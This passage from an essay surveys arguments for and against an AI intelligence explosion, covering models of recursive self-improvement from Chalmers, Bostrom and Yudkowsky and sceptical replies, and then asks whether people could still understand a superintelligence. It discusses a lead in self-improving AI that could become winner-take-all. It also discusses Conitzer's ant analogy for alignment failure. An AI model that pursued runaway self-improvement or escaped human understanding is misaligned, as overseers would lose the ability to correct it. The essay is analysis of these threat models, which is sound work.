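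Solomonoff knew that an infinity usually means the equations are no longer valid. He still thought growth by a factor of at least 100 was very likely, and compared the effect to getting a century of inventions in a single year. He admitted relying on faith that engineers would keep finding new computing technologies, as they had in the past.

The equations don't require any machine to be more intelligent than a person, because large numbers of artificial researchers are enough to produce the acceleration. Like Good, Solomonoff expected people and machines to keep talking. He wanted the machines to explain each new technology in terms people could understand, and thought people would be foolish to use a technology that no machine could explain.

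### From AI to AI++

Chalmers set out the argument so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. He defines AI as artificial intelligence at least equal to an average person's, and AI+ as intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

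1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he put the chance of it by 2100 at somewhat over half.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which engineers should eventually be able to simulate. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. For the second premise, he relies on what he calls extendible methods, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is one, because a better learning algorithm generally gives a better system. Brain simulation may not be, since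 a more accurate copy of a brain isn't a more intelligent one, but Chalmers expects that simulated brains would help researchers find an extendible method.

The third premise is Good's intelligence explosion. Chalmers calls its unstated assumption the *proportionality thesis*, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the best machine it can design is at least 10% more intelligent than the best its designer could. Forty-nine such steps would multiply intelligence by more than 100.

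The thesis leaves open how long each step takes. At two years each, 49 steps would take 98 years. But if each generation ran twice as fast as the one before, and only thinking took time, all 49 would fit into four years. To conclude that AI++ will come soon after AI+, Chalmers therefore needs the further premise that the machines will run on hardware much faster than the human brain.

The thesis also depends on how one measures intelligence. A series of machines that improves by a steady 10% on one scale improves by ever smaller percentages on a logarithmic scale. Chalmers accepts this and requires only a scale that roughly matches what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. He also shows that the argument works without general intelligence, provided that some ability, such as programming, increases the ability to create systems with more of it, and that other abilities people care about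 rise with it. Without that second condition, machines could become extraordinarily good at programming while remaining ordinary at diplomacy.

Chalmers's evidence for the thesis is thin. He points out that Alan Turing's design ability and an average person's differ by a relatively small amount, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing as important. This shows that small differences in ability can produce large differences in achievement. But Turing didn't design a mind more intelligent than his own, so the example can't show how a designer's intelligence affects the intelligence of what it designs.

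When the computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking improvements would reach a limit, Chalmers replied that, in his argument, a machine is the next in the series only if it beats the last by a fixed minimum. This answers the objection as McDermott put it, but does not establish that the next machine will exist. Chalmers acknowledged that he had no knockdown argument, said that his case might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and regretted that none of the 26 commentaries on his article had focused on that thesis.

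All three premises come with the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. It might be a war, a shortage of energy or money, or a deliberate decision. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were active prevention and a lack of motivation. Governments might ban the work, or an AI+ might conclude that building a successor was against its own interests. Diminishing returns don't count as a defeater, because they would mean the ability to build a much better successor had never existed.

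### Effort divided by difficulty

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the unstated premise into a formula in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into the system, adjusted for the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of this effort a given gain in intelligence takes. For a fast takeoff, optimization power must rise much faster than recalcitrance, or recalcitrance must fall.

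Bostrom expected the effort going into improving an AI system to rise sharply after what he called the crossover, the point at which the system itself starts to do most of that work. From then on, any gain in its ability also increases the effort available for the next gain. He saw several reasons why further improvement might be easy at that point. Enough computers might already exist to run the system much faster or in many copies. It might also learn a great deal by reading what people have already written. Or its design might lack only one idea, and the system would improve suddenly when someone found it.

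The table shows what follows from the formula if effort is proportional to the system's intelligence, I.

| What happens to difficulty as I doubles | Rate of improvement | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| It halves | proportional to I² | Hyperbolic |
| It stays the same | proportional to I | Exponential |
| It rises by 41% | proportional to √I | Eventually proportional to the square of time |
| It doubles | constant | Linear |

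Growth is therefore slower than exponential if difficulty rises at all in this way, even when machines do all the work. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, summarises a hyperbolic model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, is a thousand times higher within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting between minutes and years was highly likely. Thorstad objects that the claim of such fast growth is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence.

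Because recalcitrance means effort per unit of improvement, the formula is true by definition and can't supply that evidence. Researchers still have to find out how the difficulty of improvement changes as systems improve.

### The uranium pile

Yudkowsky calls the quantity in dispute the returns on cognitive reinvestment. A mind can use its ability to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and the returns are the ability it gains as a result. He illustrates how much can depend on a small difference in returns with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

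In a pile of uranium, each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new neutrons that each one produces. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until he shut it down after 28 minutes.

The growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were delayed, released later as fission products broke down. Counting only the prompt neutrons, released by fission itself, k was below 1. If k had been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast. The multiplication factor determines whether a reaction grows, but its speed also depends on how long each generation takes.

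Yudkowsky says explicitly that he isn't arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms aren't intelligent. He uses k to distinguish three possible futures for AI:

- If k is below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. Millions of machines as brilliant as von Neumann accomplish only slightly more than one, because the easy discoveries have gone.
- If k is slightly above 1, AI joins an economy that already reinvests what it earns, and growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky associates this view with the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted that world output would eventually double every month to a year.
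- If k is well above 1 and the gains come promptly, a machine improves its own software or acquires existing computers, and becomes superintelligent without having to wait for new chip factories.

Yudkowsky defends the last of these. He suggests that by the time such a machine had used up the quick improvements, it might be able to predict protein structures and use them to build molecular factories. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the structures of many proteins without redesigning itself, and no molecular factories followed. He offered the sequence only as an example, so this doesn't refute his general claim, but it shows how unreliable predictions of such intermediate steps are.

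Computer chess gives some support to the idea of quick gains from software. By Yudkowsky's figures, Deep Blue was rated about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 at 2.4 billion. If the two ratings are comparable, the later program would score about 95% against Deep Blue with a fifth of the computing power. But human programmers took years to make those improvements, and getting better at chess doesn't make a chess program better at programming.

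Yudkowsky also argues that economic history understates what AI could do. People have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computing, but never in larger brains, faster neurons or better mental algorithms. An AI system could reinvest in all of these, so he expects it to grow much faster than the human trend. This is a good reason not to treat past economic growth as a ceiling, but it doesn't show how much faster AI would grow, because nobody had yet measured the returns on improving a mind directly.

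### What hominid brains can show

Yudkowsky looks to human evolution for evidence about minds themselves. Later gains in intelligence don't seem to have taken far longer than earlier ones, as they should have if each gain had required exponentially more work from natural selection. *Australopithecus* appeared roughly four million years ago, *Homo erectus* about two million and *Homo sapiens* about 300,000, so the second step took no longer than the first. Human brains are also only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, not a hundred times.

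His second argument concerns energy. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so a large brain has to be useful enough to justify that energy. If a mutation allowed the same thinking with slightly less brain, and more thinking were of little use, brains would have shrunk. Instead, they grew over most of human evolution, which suggests that better mental algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable. This is similar to the Jevons paradox in economics: when lighting becomes more efficient, people may buy so much more of it that they spend more on lighting in total.

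This is fair evidence against the view that any gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware, at least between apes and people. But we can learn very little from it about the size of the returns, as Yudkowsky concedes. Fossil skulls show how large brains were but not how well they worked, so nobody can tell whether the later step was as large as the earlier one. Evolution also selects for surviving children, not intelligence as such. Language may have made small mental improvements unusually valuable by letting people accumulate knowledge, and that gain could happen only once. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people, which suggests that the pressure for larger brains eventually weakened. There is also a selection effect, because nobody can study the fossils on planets where intelligence was too hard to evolve.

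The harder problem is that natural selection didn't become more intelligent as brains improved. The fossils are evidence of how difficult it was for a blind process to improve minds, whereas Good's argument is about improved minds taking over that work. Yudkowsky connects the two by supposing that the difficulty stays the same while the mind's own ability sets the pace. But he accepts that the difficulty is almost certainly different for human engineers or AI systems than it was for evolution. He argues more convincingly that it would be a strange coincidence if improvement suddenly became much harder just above the human level. That makes a barrier at human intelligence unlikely and supports the claim that machines could go well beyond it, but a gradual rise in difficulty could still prevent an explosion.

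Yudkowsky did draw one testable conclusion. He expected a self-improving system either to get stuck without outside help or to improve rapidly, and he thought only systems within a narrow range of ability would improve slowly and steadily. If AI systems improved themselves substantially over a long period without human help, but progress sped up only a little, that would be evidence against his view.

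## The case that self-improvement would slow down

Most sceptics about the intelligence explosion expect improvement to get steadily harder, and the fossil evidence Yudkowsky cites can't rule this out. Some conclude that progress wouldn't speed up at all, and others that it would speed up for a time and then slow down. A few object only to the idea that one system would leave the rest of the world behind. All of these objections are to claims about acceleration, so they matter less for the capability gap, which slow progress could also open.

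Thorstad makes the fullest case that acceleration wouldn't last. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he denies that their intelligence would keep growing at an accelerating rate until they were hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people. He takes the singularity to require roughly this kind of growth, and he calls the claim that it would happen extraordinary, meaning improbable before anyone looks at the evidence.

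In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten wrote that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. Human population is an important exception. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found in 1993 that over the past million years the population's growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to its size, which is hyperbolic growth. But population also shows how such growth ends. Thorstad recalls a 1960 model that extended the curve to an infinite population in 2026. Instead, the growth rate peaked in the 1960s, and the world has about 8.3 billion people in 2026.

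### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad argues that discoveries get harder to make as research continues, much as fish get harder to catch in a pond that is never restocked. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars spent on research. In the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

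In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. They found that sustaining Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chip density kept doubling, so each researcher contributed about an eighteenth as much to its growth rate. They also found research effort rising and productivity falling across a range of other industries, products and firms.

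Bostrom's case for hyperbolic growth assumes that improvement gets easier as a system becomes more intelligent. He reached that assumption by supposing that AI systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant human effort. Thorstad replies that the effort had risen eighteen-fold, and that doubling the hardware doesn't double the intelligence. He also objects to Chalmers's example of Turing, because Turing worked when computing was new and the easy discoveries were still available. Success at that stage is weak evidence of what happens after many rounds of improvement.

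Thorstad points out that using machines as researchers would not make the remaining ideas easier to find, because the difficulty lies in the problem. But it could greatly increase the number of researchers. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of human researchers needed to keep chips improving at the same pace rose 18-fold, or about 7% a year. Chip density rose about three-million-fold over the same period, assuming it doubled every two years. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, better chips could have increased their number far faster than the work got harder.

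Factories would still have taken years to build, and the difficulty of improving AI software may rise faster than it did for chips. But the figures for Moore's law can't show that automated research would slow down. Whether it would depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty of further progress, which takeoff models express as the returns to research, r. Thorstad's argument therefore counts only against a long acceleration, and only if difficulty eventually grows faster than effort.

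### Bottlenecks and ceilings

A process with many steps can't run faster than its slowest steps allow. Thorstad takes this point from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. Suppose AI could instantly do nine-tenths of the work of building a better system but could not speed up the rest. The job would still take a tenth as long as before. The remaining tenth might include waiting for experiments to finish or for a new power station to be built.

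Thorstad concludes that one bottleneck could halt an intelligence explosion, but his example supports only the weaker claim that a bottleneck limits how fast research can go. If the work took a tenth as long, researchers could make a decade of progress every year, and they would have a strong reason to find a way around the bottleneck. How much a shortage of computing power would slow automated research is an empirical question.

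Self-improvement also faces physical and financial limits. A new chip factory costs billions of dollars, tightly packed transistors overheat, and by Thorstad's account the smallest are only about ten times as wide as an atom. An AI system that improved its own software would need no new factories, but Thorstad suggests that programmers may already be close to the best possible algorithms for some tasks. He doesn't estimate how close. The human brain is a reason to think there is still plenty of room for improvement, since it runs on about 20 watts and learns a language from far less text than any current model.

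Ord adds that growth might stop well below the limits of physics. It could stop at the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or because the training data leave out what people know but never write down. All these limits count against a long acceleration, but a few years of very fast progress could still take AI well past human ability before it reached one of them.

### Chess and the choice of scale

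Thorstad also doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power had produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling.

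One reason for such results, the computer scientist Toby Walsh argues in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, is that some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that faster computers don't help much. If each extra class in a school timetable doubles the work of finding the best arrangement, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more classes in the same time. Walsh accepts that approximate methods often do much better, but they also have limits.

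In January 2018, on the blog of Princeton CITP, the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, Felten used chess to argue against Good. Chess players have Elo ratings, and someone whose rating is 100 points above an opponent's should expect to take 64% of the points. The ratings of chess programs had risen in nearly a straight line for over thirty years, while hardware and algorithms both improved exponentially. Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess, so that a machine's skill as a designer rose only with the logarithm of its intelligence, I. Then

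dI/dt = k log I,

and after a long time T, intelligence is roughly proportional to T log T, which is barely more than linear growth.

The table compares this assumption with two others. In every row, intelligence starts at 2 and is initially rising by 1 unit a year.

| Rate of improvement | Time for intelligence to reach 1,024 |
|---|---|
| Constant | 1,022 years |
| Proportional to the logarithm of intelligence | about 125 years |
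| Proportional to intelligence | about 12.5 years |

On Felten's assumption, the machine eventually gains 10 units a year, ten times as many as at the start, but its percentage growth falls from 50% a year to 1%. The assumption rules out any meaningful acceleration, although Felten called it only "very plausible" and left the burden of proof with those who predict an intelligence explosion.

Ord objects to the Elo scale. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which gives the odds of winning. Chess programs had been gaining about 50 points a year, so their ratings rose linearly while their odds against a fixed opponent grew exponentially, by about 33% a year.

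Felten had already answered this objection in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He agreed that ratings and odds make identical predictions but considered ratings more natural, because Arpad Elo had devised them long before anyone was arguing about AI and the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 points wide. Those are good reasons to rank players by rating, but they hardly show that equal steps in rating are equal steps in intelligence. There is no better reason to think that the odds measure intelligence.

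Changing the scale can turn exponential growth into linear growth, but Ord shows that it can't hide a true mathematical singularity. If a quantity passes every finite level by some date, its logarithm does too. Evidence from chess can't settle the dispute on either scale, because chess programs don't design their successors. To settle it, researchers would have to measure how much improvements in AI systems speed up AI research.

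Chess also has a ceiling, since nobody can play better than perfectly. Felten cited an estimate that perfect play would rate about 3,600, and expected progress to level off within a few years. Some rating lists now put the best programs slightly above 3,600, so the estimate may have been too low, although ratings from different lists aren't strictly comparable. Even a ceiling of 3,600 would be far above human play. A player rated 2,850, about the level of the best humans, could expect to score little more than 1% of the points against a perfect opponent.

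### The fast-thinking dog

Walsh, writing in 2016, expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but not through runaway growth. One of his arguments adapts Vinge's example of the dog. A dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess, so faster chips alone won't make a machine more intelligent. This is a fair answer to anyone who predicts superintelligence from processor speed alone. It works less well against Solomonoff, whose argument starts with machines that can already do a researcher's job. A competent scientist who thought a hundred times as fast could do a century's thinking in a year, so Walsh's example doesn't rule out acceleration once machines can do research.

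Walsh gave more weight to the difference between doing a task well and being able to improve at it. People can learn a particular job fairly easily, but learning to learn better is much harder, and average performance on IQ tests has risen only slowly over a century. Deep learning had made computers better at recognising speech, but it had not improved its own algorithms; people had devised every improvement to them. If AI systems couldn't improve the methods used to build them, they couldn't accelerate AI progress.

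That is no longer true of AI systems. Ord mentions 2016 work in which AI found better methods for training neural networks, and a 2022 system that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the main operation in such networks. By 2026, AI systems were helping to write code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them.

At the end of November 2025, El Louadi (2025) went further than Walsh in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. He wrote that the record contained "exactly zero instances" of what Good had described, and that human researchers had originated every major advance in AI design. An intelligence explosion still hasn't happened, and no system is known to have kept improving itself for long without human direction. But El Louadi also classed recursive self-improvement as unobserved, which was already doubtful. In May 2025 Google DeepMind had announced that AlphaEvolve, a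 coding system built on its Gemini models, had found a way to cut Gemini's training time by 1%, a tiny gain but one that came from an AI system helping to build its successor.

El Louadi's two main graphs are weak evidence too. One shows AI performance improving smoothly, but he calculated that curve from the growth in computing power and a known scaling law, so it could not have shown any acceleration caused by AI systems improving themselves. The other shows annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while research spending rose nearly fivefold. But by 2025 the best models were already scoring around 90%, which left little room for further gains.

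### Brains and their surroundings

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, questioned whether a designer could raise intelligence simply by improving the brain, arguing that intelligence also depends on a body, an environment and a culture. Children who grow up without human company don't develop ordinary human abilities, although their brains are human. Most of what people can do comes from language, books, tools and institutions, so a better brain in the same surroundings would soon reach the limits they set.

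Chollet wrote that no individual has designed a mind better than their own. If such a mind is ever designed, he argued, it will be the work of a whole civilisation over many generations, and civilisation already improves itself. Science has used exponentially more people and computers, but he thought it made only linear progress because the obstacles grew as fast as the resources. He expected AI to become part of this process without speeding it up.

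Whether scientific progress is linear depends on the scale used to measure it, as it does for chess. Chollet's point about culture also applies less well to today's systems than to an isolated brain, because developers train language models on much of what civilisation has written down, and the models can use search engines and write programs. But they still need the outside world for new facts. If an AI system designs a drug, doctors still have to give it to patients and wait for the results to find out whether it works.

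### One project or a whole economy

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion for several weeks on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they then shared. Hanson accepted that AI would speed up economic growth enormously, but he doubted that one small project could improve itself in private until it overtook everyone else combined.

Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that plans to take over the world by using its tools to build better tools. He thought investors should be sceptical. Douglas Engelbart, who developed the computer mouse in the 1960s, had similarly hoped that computer tools would help his team build better ones. His ideas spread through the industry, but his laboratory never dominated it. Hanson thought that most progress consists of many small innovations scattered across the economy, and that a company that buys parts and borrows ideas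 from others will usually beat one that makes everything itself.

Yudkowsky replied that UberTool, unlike an AI system, couldn't improve the brains that do its thinking. He also expected that a few deep insights about how minds work would matter more than a large stock of knowledge.

So far, Hanson has been right that no small project would get far ahead of the rest on its own. Building a leading AI system now takes billions of dollars, and several companies have stayed within months of one another. His praise during the debate for Cyc, a database of common-sense facts that people entered by hand, has held up less well. Neural networks have since learned far more from ordinary text.

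Competition might not stay so close once AI does most of the research. Suppose one company automates its research six months before its nearest rival, and this makes its research ten times as fast. By the time the rival automates its own research, the leader will have made five years of progress at the old pace. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement could make a winner-take-all outcome more likely in this way. Hanson denies only that one system would get far ahead of the rest. Whether he is right depends on how quickly ideas, staff and products spread from the leader to its competitors.

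James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas gave the argument a new form in *Science* in 2026, claiming that the next intelligence explosion would be social. They argue that human intelligence grew largely because people found new ways to think together, such as language and institutions. They expect the next leap to come from large numbers of AI agents and people who divide up work and check one another. The result would resemble a growing city more than a single enormous mind. They therefore accept the idea of an intelligence explosion but reject the idea that a lone runaway system would produce it. But one company could own most of the agents in such a society, and the society could still leave people far behind if machines did nearly all the thinking.

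## The case that people could no longer communicate with a superintelligence

A wide capability gap, whether it opens in a year or over a century, doesn't by itself stop people and machines from communicating. Anyone who thinks it would has to explain why, and few writers have done so at length. Much of the case consists of short predictions and comparisons with animals, and the philosophers whose work best supports it were writing about other subjects.

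### Kurzweil's divide

Kurzweil made the best-known prediction, that in 2099 people who don't use neural implants will be "unable to meaningfully participate in dialogs with those who do". It appeared in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and he repeated it in *Merging Human and Machine* (Kurzweil, 2000), an article for a computer graphics magazine.

The two groups that cannot communicate here are enhanced and unenhanced people, who both still think with neurons, rather than humans and machines. In Kurzweil's 2099, nobody can draw a clear line between humans and computers, and most minds are software that claims to be human. He expected that by 2029, most communication involving a person would be between a person and a machine.

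He gives no argument for the prediction, but the next entry in the timeline suggests one. He predicts that by 2099 most published information will come in a format that minds can absorb instantly. Someone without implants would presumably still have to read it, which would take much longer. People with implants could solve this problem by slowing down.

*The Web Within Us* (Kurzweil, 1999) is also about pace. Kurzweil argues that technology will clearly move too fast, eventually, for unenhanced people to keep up. He imagines scientists a million times as intelligent as today's and a million times as fast, who could make a century of progress in an hour. But a million hours is 114 years, so their speed alone accounts for the century. He proposes that people keep up by merging with the machines, but he doesn't show that there are ideas an unenhanced person could never grasp.

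### A faster mind and a better one

Vinge's argument was mainly about prediction, and he began with his own trade, science fiction. Its writers could once set galactic empires millions of years in the future. By 1993, he wrote, they felt "an opaque wall across the future", and even an interplanetary civilisation seemed to lie beyond it. He said he could offer only analogies for what would happen a month or two after the singularity, or even a day or two after.

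People may be able to predict a machine without understanding it, and the reverse is also possible. In an online debate collected in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, one contributor argued that people might be "as ants" to later intelligences and still predict some of what they do. Creatures with far simpler minds already anticipate the human habits that matter to them and survive, often at people's expense.

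Vinge more usefully distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A *weakly superhuman* mind is like a human mind but much faster. A *strongly superhuman* mind is better in some way that speed alone can't achieve. He illustrated the difference with his example of a dog's mind run at high speed, but added that the result might change if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. He thought most speculation about superintelligence described the weak kind. He considered the strong kind a better guide to the future, but found it hard to say what it would be like.

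Vinge also gave a reason to doubt that merging with machines would let everyone keep communicating. In another version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he argued that a mind could live for thousands of years without repeating itself only if it kept growing. He wondered what fellow-feeling such a mind could have, looking back, for the person it had once been. Kurzweil's divide might then reappear among the enhanced, between people with old implants and people with new ones.

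### Two years for a one-minute reply

Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence, and each would make communication difficult in a different way.

A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At a million times human speed, which Vinge imagined for his prisoner, it would experience a one-minute wait for a person's reply as about 1.9 years. Each word of ordinary speech would seem to take more than four days to arrive. Bostrom expected very fast minds to talk mostly to one another.

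The machine would do a year's thinking every 32 seconds, so people would have only that long to learn what it had concluded before it finished another year's work. The table assumes a person who reads 250 words a minute without stopping.

| Machine's speed relative to a person | Machine time that passes in one human minute | Words a person can read per year of machine time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 minutes | 13 million |
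| 1,000 times | 17 hours | 130,000 |
| 10,000 times | 7 days | 13,000 |
| 1,000,000 times | 1.9 years | 130 |

If a machine works a thousand times faster than a human, a person trying to keep up has time to read a long book about each subjective year of its work, which is more than most scientists write about a year of their own. If the machine works a million times faster, the person has time to read only a short paragraph about each of those years.

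Delay doesn't make a message meaningless, however. In the 1780s, an East India Company official in Calcutta could wait a year or more for London to answer a letter, and the two offices still understood each other. A fast machine could also work on something else while it waited, or run a slower copy of itself for conversation. In practice, people could no longer follow everything it did, because it might make thousands more decisions by the time they understood one. But a human mind could have taken each step in its reasoning, so a person with enough time could follow any part of it.

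*Collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system, including human organisations. A small-scale example from mathematics is the proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. It fills tens of thousands of pages by about a hundred authors. Specialists can understand any part of it, but hardly anyone has read the whole. A society of a billion artificial researchers could produce work like this in every field at once. Here too the limit is practical, because the difficulty comes from the amount of material rather than any single idea.

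*Quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom compares the gap between it and people to the gap between people and other animals. He suggests that such a mind might have talents that no human has, just as people have a talent for language that other animals lack. Only this kind of superintelligence would support the claim that people could never understand a machine's conclusions, however much time and help they had.

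Bostrom argues that any one of the three kinds could eventually build the other two, so they may not stay separate. A machine running at a million times human speed would do about 900 years of thinking in an eight-hour day, and it could spend that time designing a better kind of mind. Even if people could talk to the first superintelligence, they might therefore be unable to talk to the ones it designs.

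### The staircase

The argument that people couldn't understand a mind better than a human one in Bostrom's third sense starts from animals, because nobody has met such a mind. In 2008, Yudkowsky drew intelligence as a line that includes a mouse and a chimpanzee, on which the village idiot and Einstein almost coincide. People tend to picture a shorter line with those two at opposite ends. He reasoned that all healthy people share the same complex brain design, because sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation and would break up any elaborate mental machinery that only a few people had.

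Yudkowsky used the line to argue that AI might pass through the human range quickly. It also means we can't take reassurance from Einstein's popular book explaining relativity to ordinary readers, because if Yudkowsky is right, the gap in intelligence between Einstein and those readers was very small.

In *The AI Revolution* (2015), the blogger Tim Urban pictures intelligence as a staircase rather than a line. He imagines a machine two steps above people, as far above them as they are above chimpanzees. A chimpanzee can't build a skyscraper or grasp that anyone built one. Urban writes that people would likewise be unable to understand what the machine could do, "even if the machine tried to explain it to us". A machine near the top of the staircase would be as far above people as people are above ants, and could spend years trying to teach them the simplest part of what it knew without succeeding.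 Mike Industries' *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016) reproduces the passage.

Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. No amount of teaching would get a chimpanzee to understand how people build a skyscraper.
2. The chimpanzee's kind of mind is the reason, not a shortage of time or good teachers.
3. A machine could be as far above people as people are above chimpanzees.
4. A gap of that size has the same effect wherever it falls on the staircase.
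5. So no amount of teaching would get people to understand some of what the machine does.

The first step has some experimental support. In the 1970s, the psychologist Herbert Terrace and his colleagues spent nearly four years teaching sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. He learned about 125 signs, but Terrace concluded that he used them mostly to get things he wanted and never formed a real sentence. A chimpanzee that couldn't form a sentence after years of daily lessons would be far from understanding an explanation of steel frames and mortgages.

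*Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention* (Kottke, 2015) quotes a passage in which Urban describes an intelligence explosion carrying the machine up the staircase of intelligence. The argument about communication doesn't depend on such an explosion. It assumes that equal gaps have equal effects, which the staircase illustrates but doesn't prove. Critics reply that language and abstract thought put people in a different position from every animal below them.

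### Humans who serve ants

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer offers a more careful version in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* He expects a superintelligence to have options that no human could have dreamed of, which means no human can give an example of one. So he imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them. The humans do what the ants want, as the ants themselves conceive of it, rather than what humans would consider good for ants. Conitzer assumes that the humans obey, so nothing that goes wrong is due to rebellion.

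He tells the story in seven short memoirs, each with different rules. In the first, the humans build bridges and spear anteaters but never study disease, so they can't help when the colonies start dying. In the second, they are free to act as they like and get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters by the million and release them beside the colonies. The ants couldn't have foreseen this, and nobody can explain it to them afterwards because they can't understand what an anteater farm is.

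The fourth memoir is the most relevant to communication. The humans may study anything but can help the ants only by telling them things, as in proposals for AI systems that only answer questions. After some effort they tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infectious disease, and a fungus kills the ants. Under the next set of rules, the humans may act on their knowledge only in ways the ants would recognise, so they can steer an infected ant away from the colony but can't use an antifungal.

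By the seventh memoir, a council of humans is trying to work out what the ants would want if they could understand what humans understand. It decides to send some ants through space at near light speed so that they can watch other colonies develop at a faster pace. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand such a choice would no longer be the same kind of creature.

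Conitzer builds on Urban by arguing that communication can fail in both directions. The humans can't explain the fungus to the ants, and the ants can't give the humans useful instructions about antifungals or spaceships, because ant concepts are "an awkward fit at best" for such things. A government that told a superintelligence to protect human dignity might have the same trouble. The machine could know exactly how people use the word "dignity" and still be unable to tell from it which of two unimaginable futures they would prefer.

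Conitzer doesn't claim that AI will surpass people as far as people surpass ants. It might be only somewhat better than us, understanding every subject at a level that a gifted person could barely reach in one after a lifetime of study. People could then still contribute usefully to decisions. He finds it implausible that a species as recent as ours already has close to the best possible mind. He finds it more plausible that language, culture and help from AI could keep extending human understanding, but this would be enough only if nothing important lay permanently out of reach.

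He mentions quantum physics as a sign that something might, since people still struggle to understand it intuitively after a century. The example is weak because physicists teach the theory to undergraduates and use it to predict experiments with great precision. They have no agreed picture of the underlying reality, but a person may not need one to make good use of a superintelligence's advice.

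Conitzer takes more seriously the possibility of a system that far exceeds people in speed or engineering but understands the world less well than they do in other respects. Such a system could kill everyone even if people could follow all of its thoughts.

### Problems and mysteries

Animal comparisons show that some minds can't reach some ideas. Two thinkers have argued that human minds have limits of the same sort.

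In *Reflections on Language* (1975), the linguist Noam Chomsky divided open questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to answer, and mysteries, which they are not. He has often illustrated the difference with rats, which can learn complicated mazes but not one that requires a right turn at every prime-numbered junction, because a rat can't form the concept of a prime number.

Chomsky also argues from how people learn that some ideas must be beyond us. In his view, children can learn a language from patchy evidence, and scientists can find deep theories from limited data, only because the mind's inborn structure favours some ideas over others. The same structure must put other ideas out of reach, just as the genes that give an embryo arms prevent it from growing wings.

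The philosopher Colin McGinn defined the idea in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). A mind is *cognitively closed* to a property if it can't form the concepts needed to understand that property. McGinn's example is whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. People learn about their experiences through introspection and about brain tissue through observation, but neither method reveals the link between the two. Theories built to explain those observations only add more physical concepts, so they don't reveal it either. McGinn concluded that people will never understand the link, although he held that it is real and natural. He stressed that a property closed to one kind of mind may be open to another.

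If McGinn is right, a superintelligence might know how brains produce consciousness but be unable, even in principle, to explain it to people. McGinn disagreed with Kurzweil and denied that computation alone could make a machine conscious.

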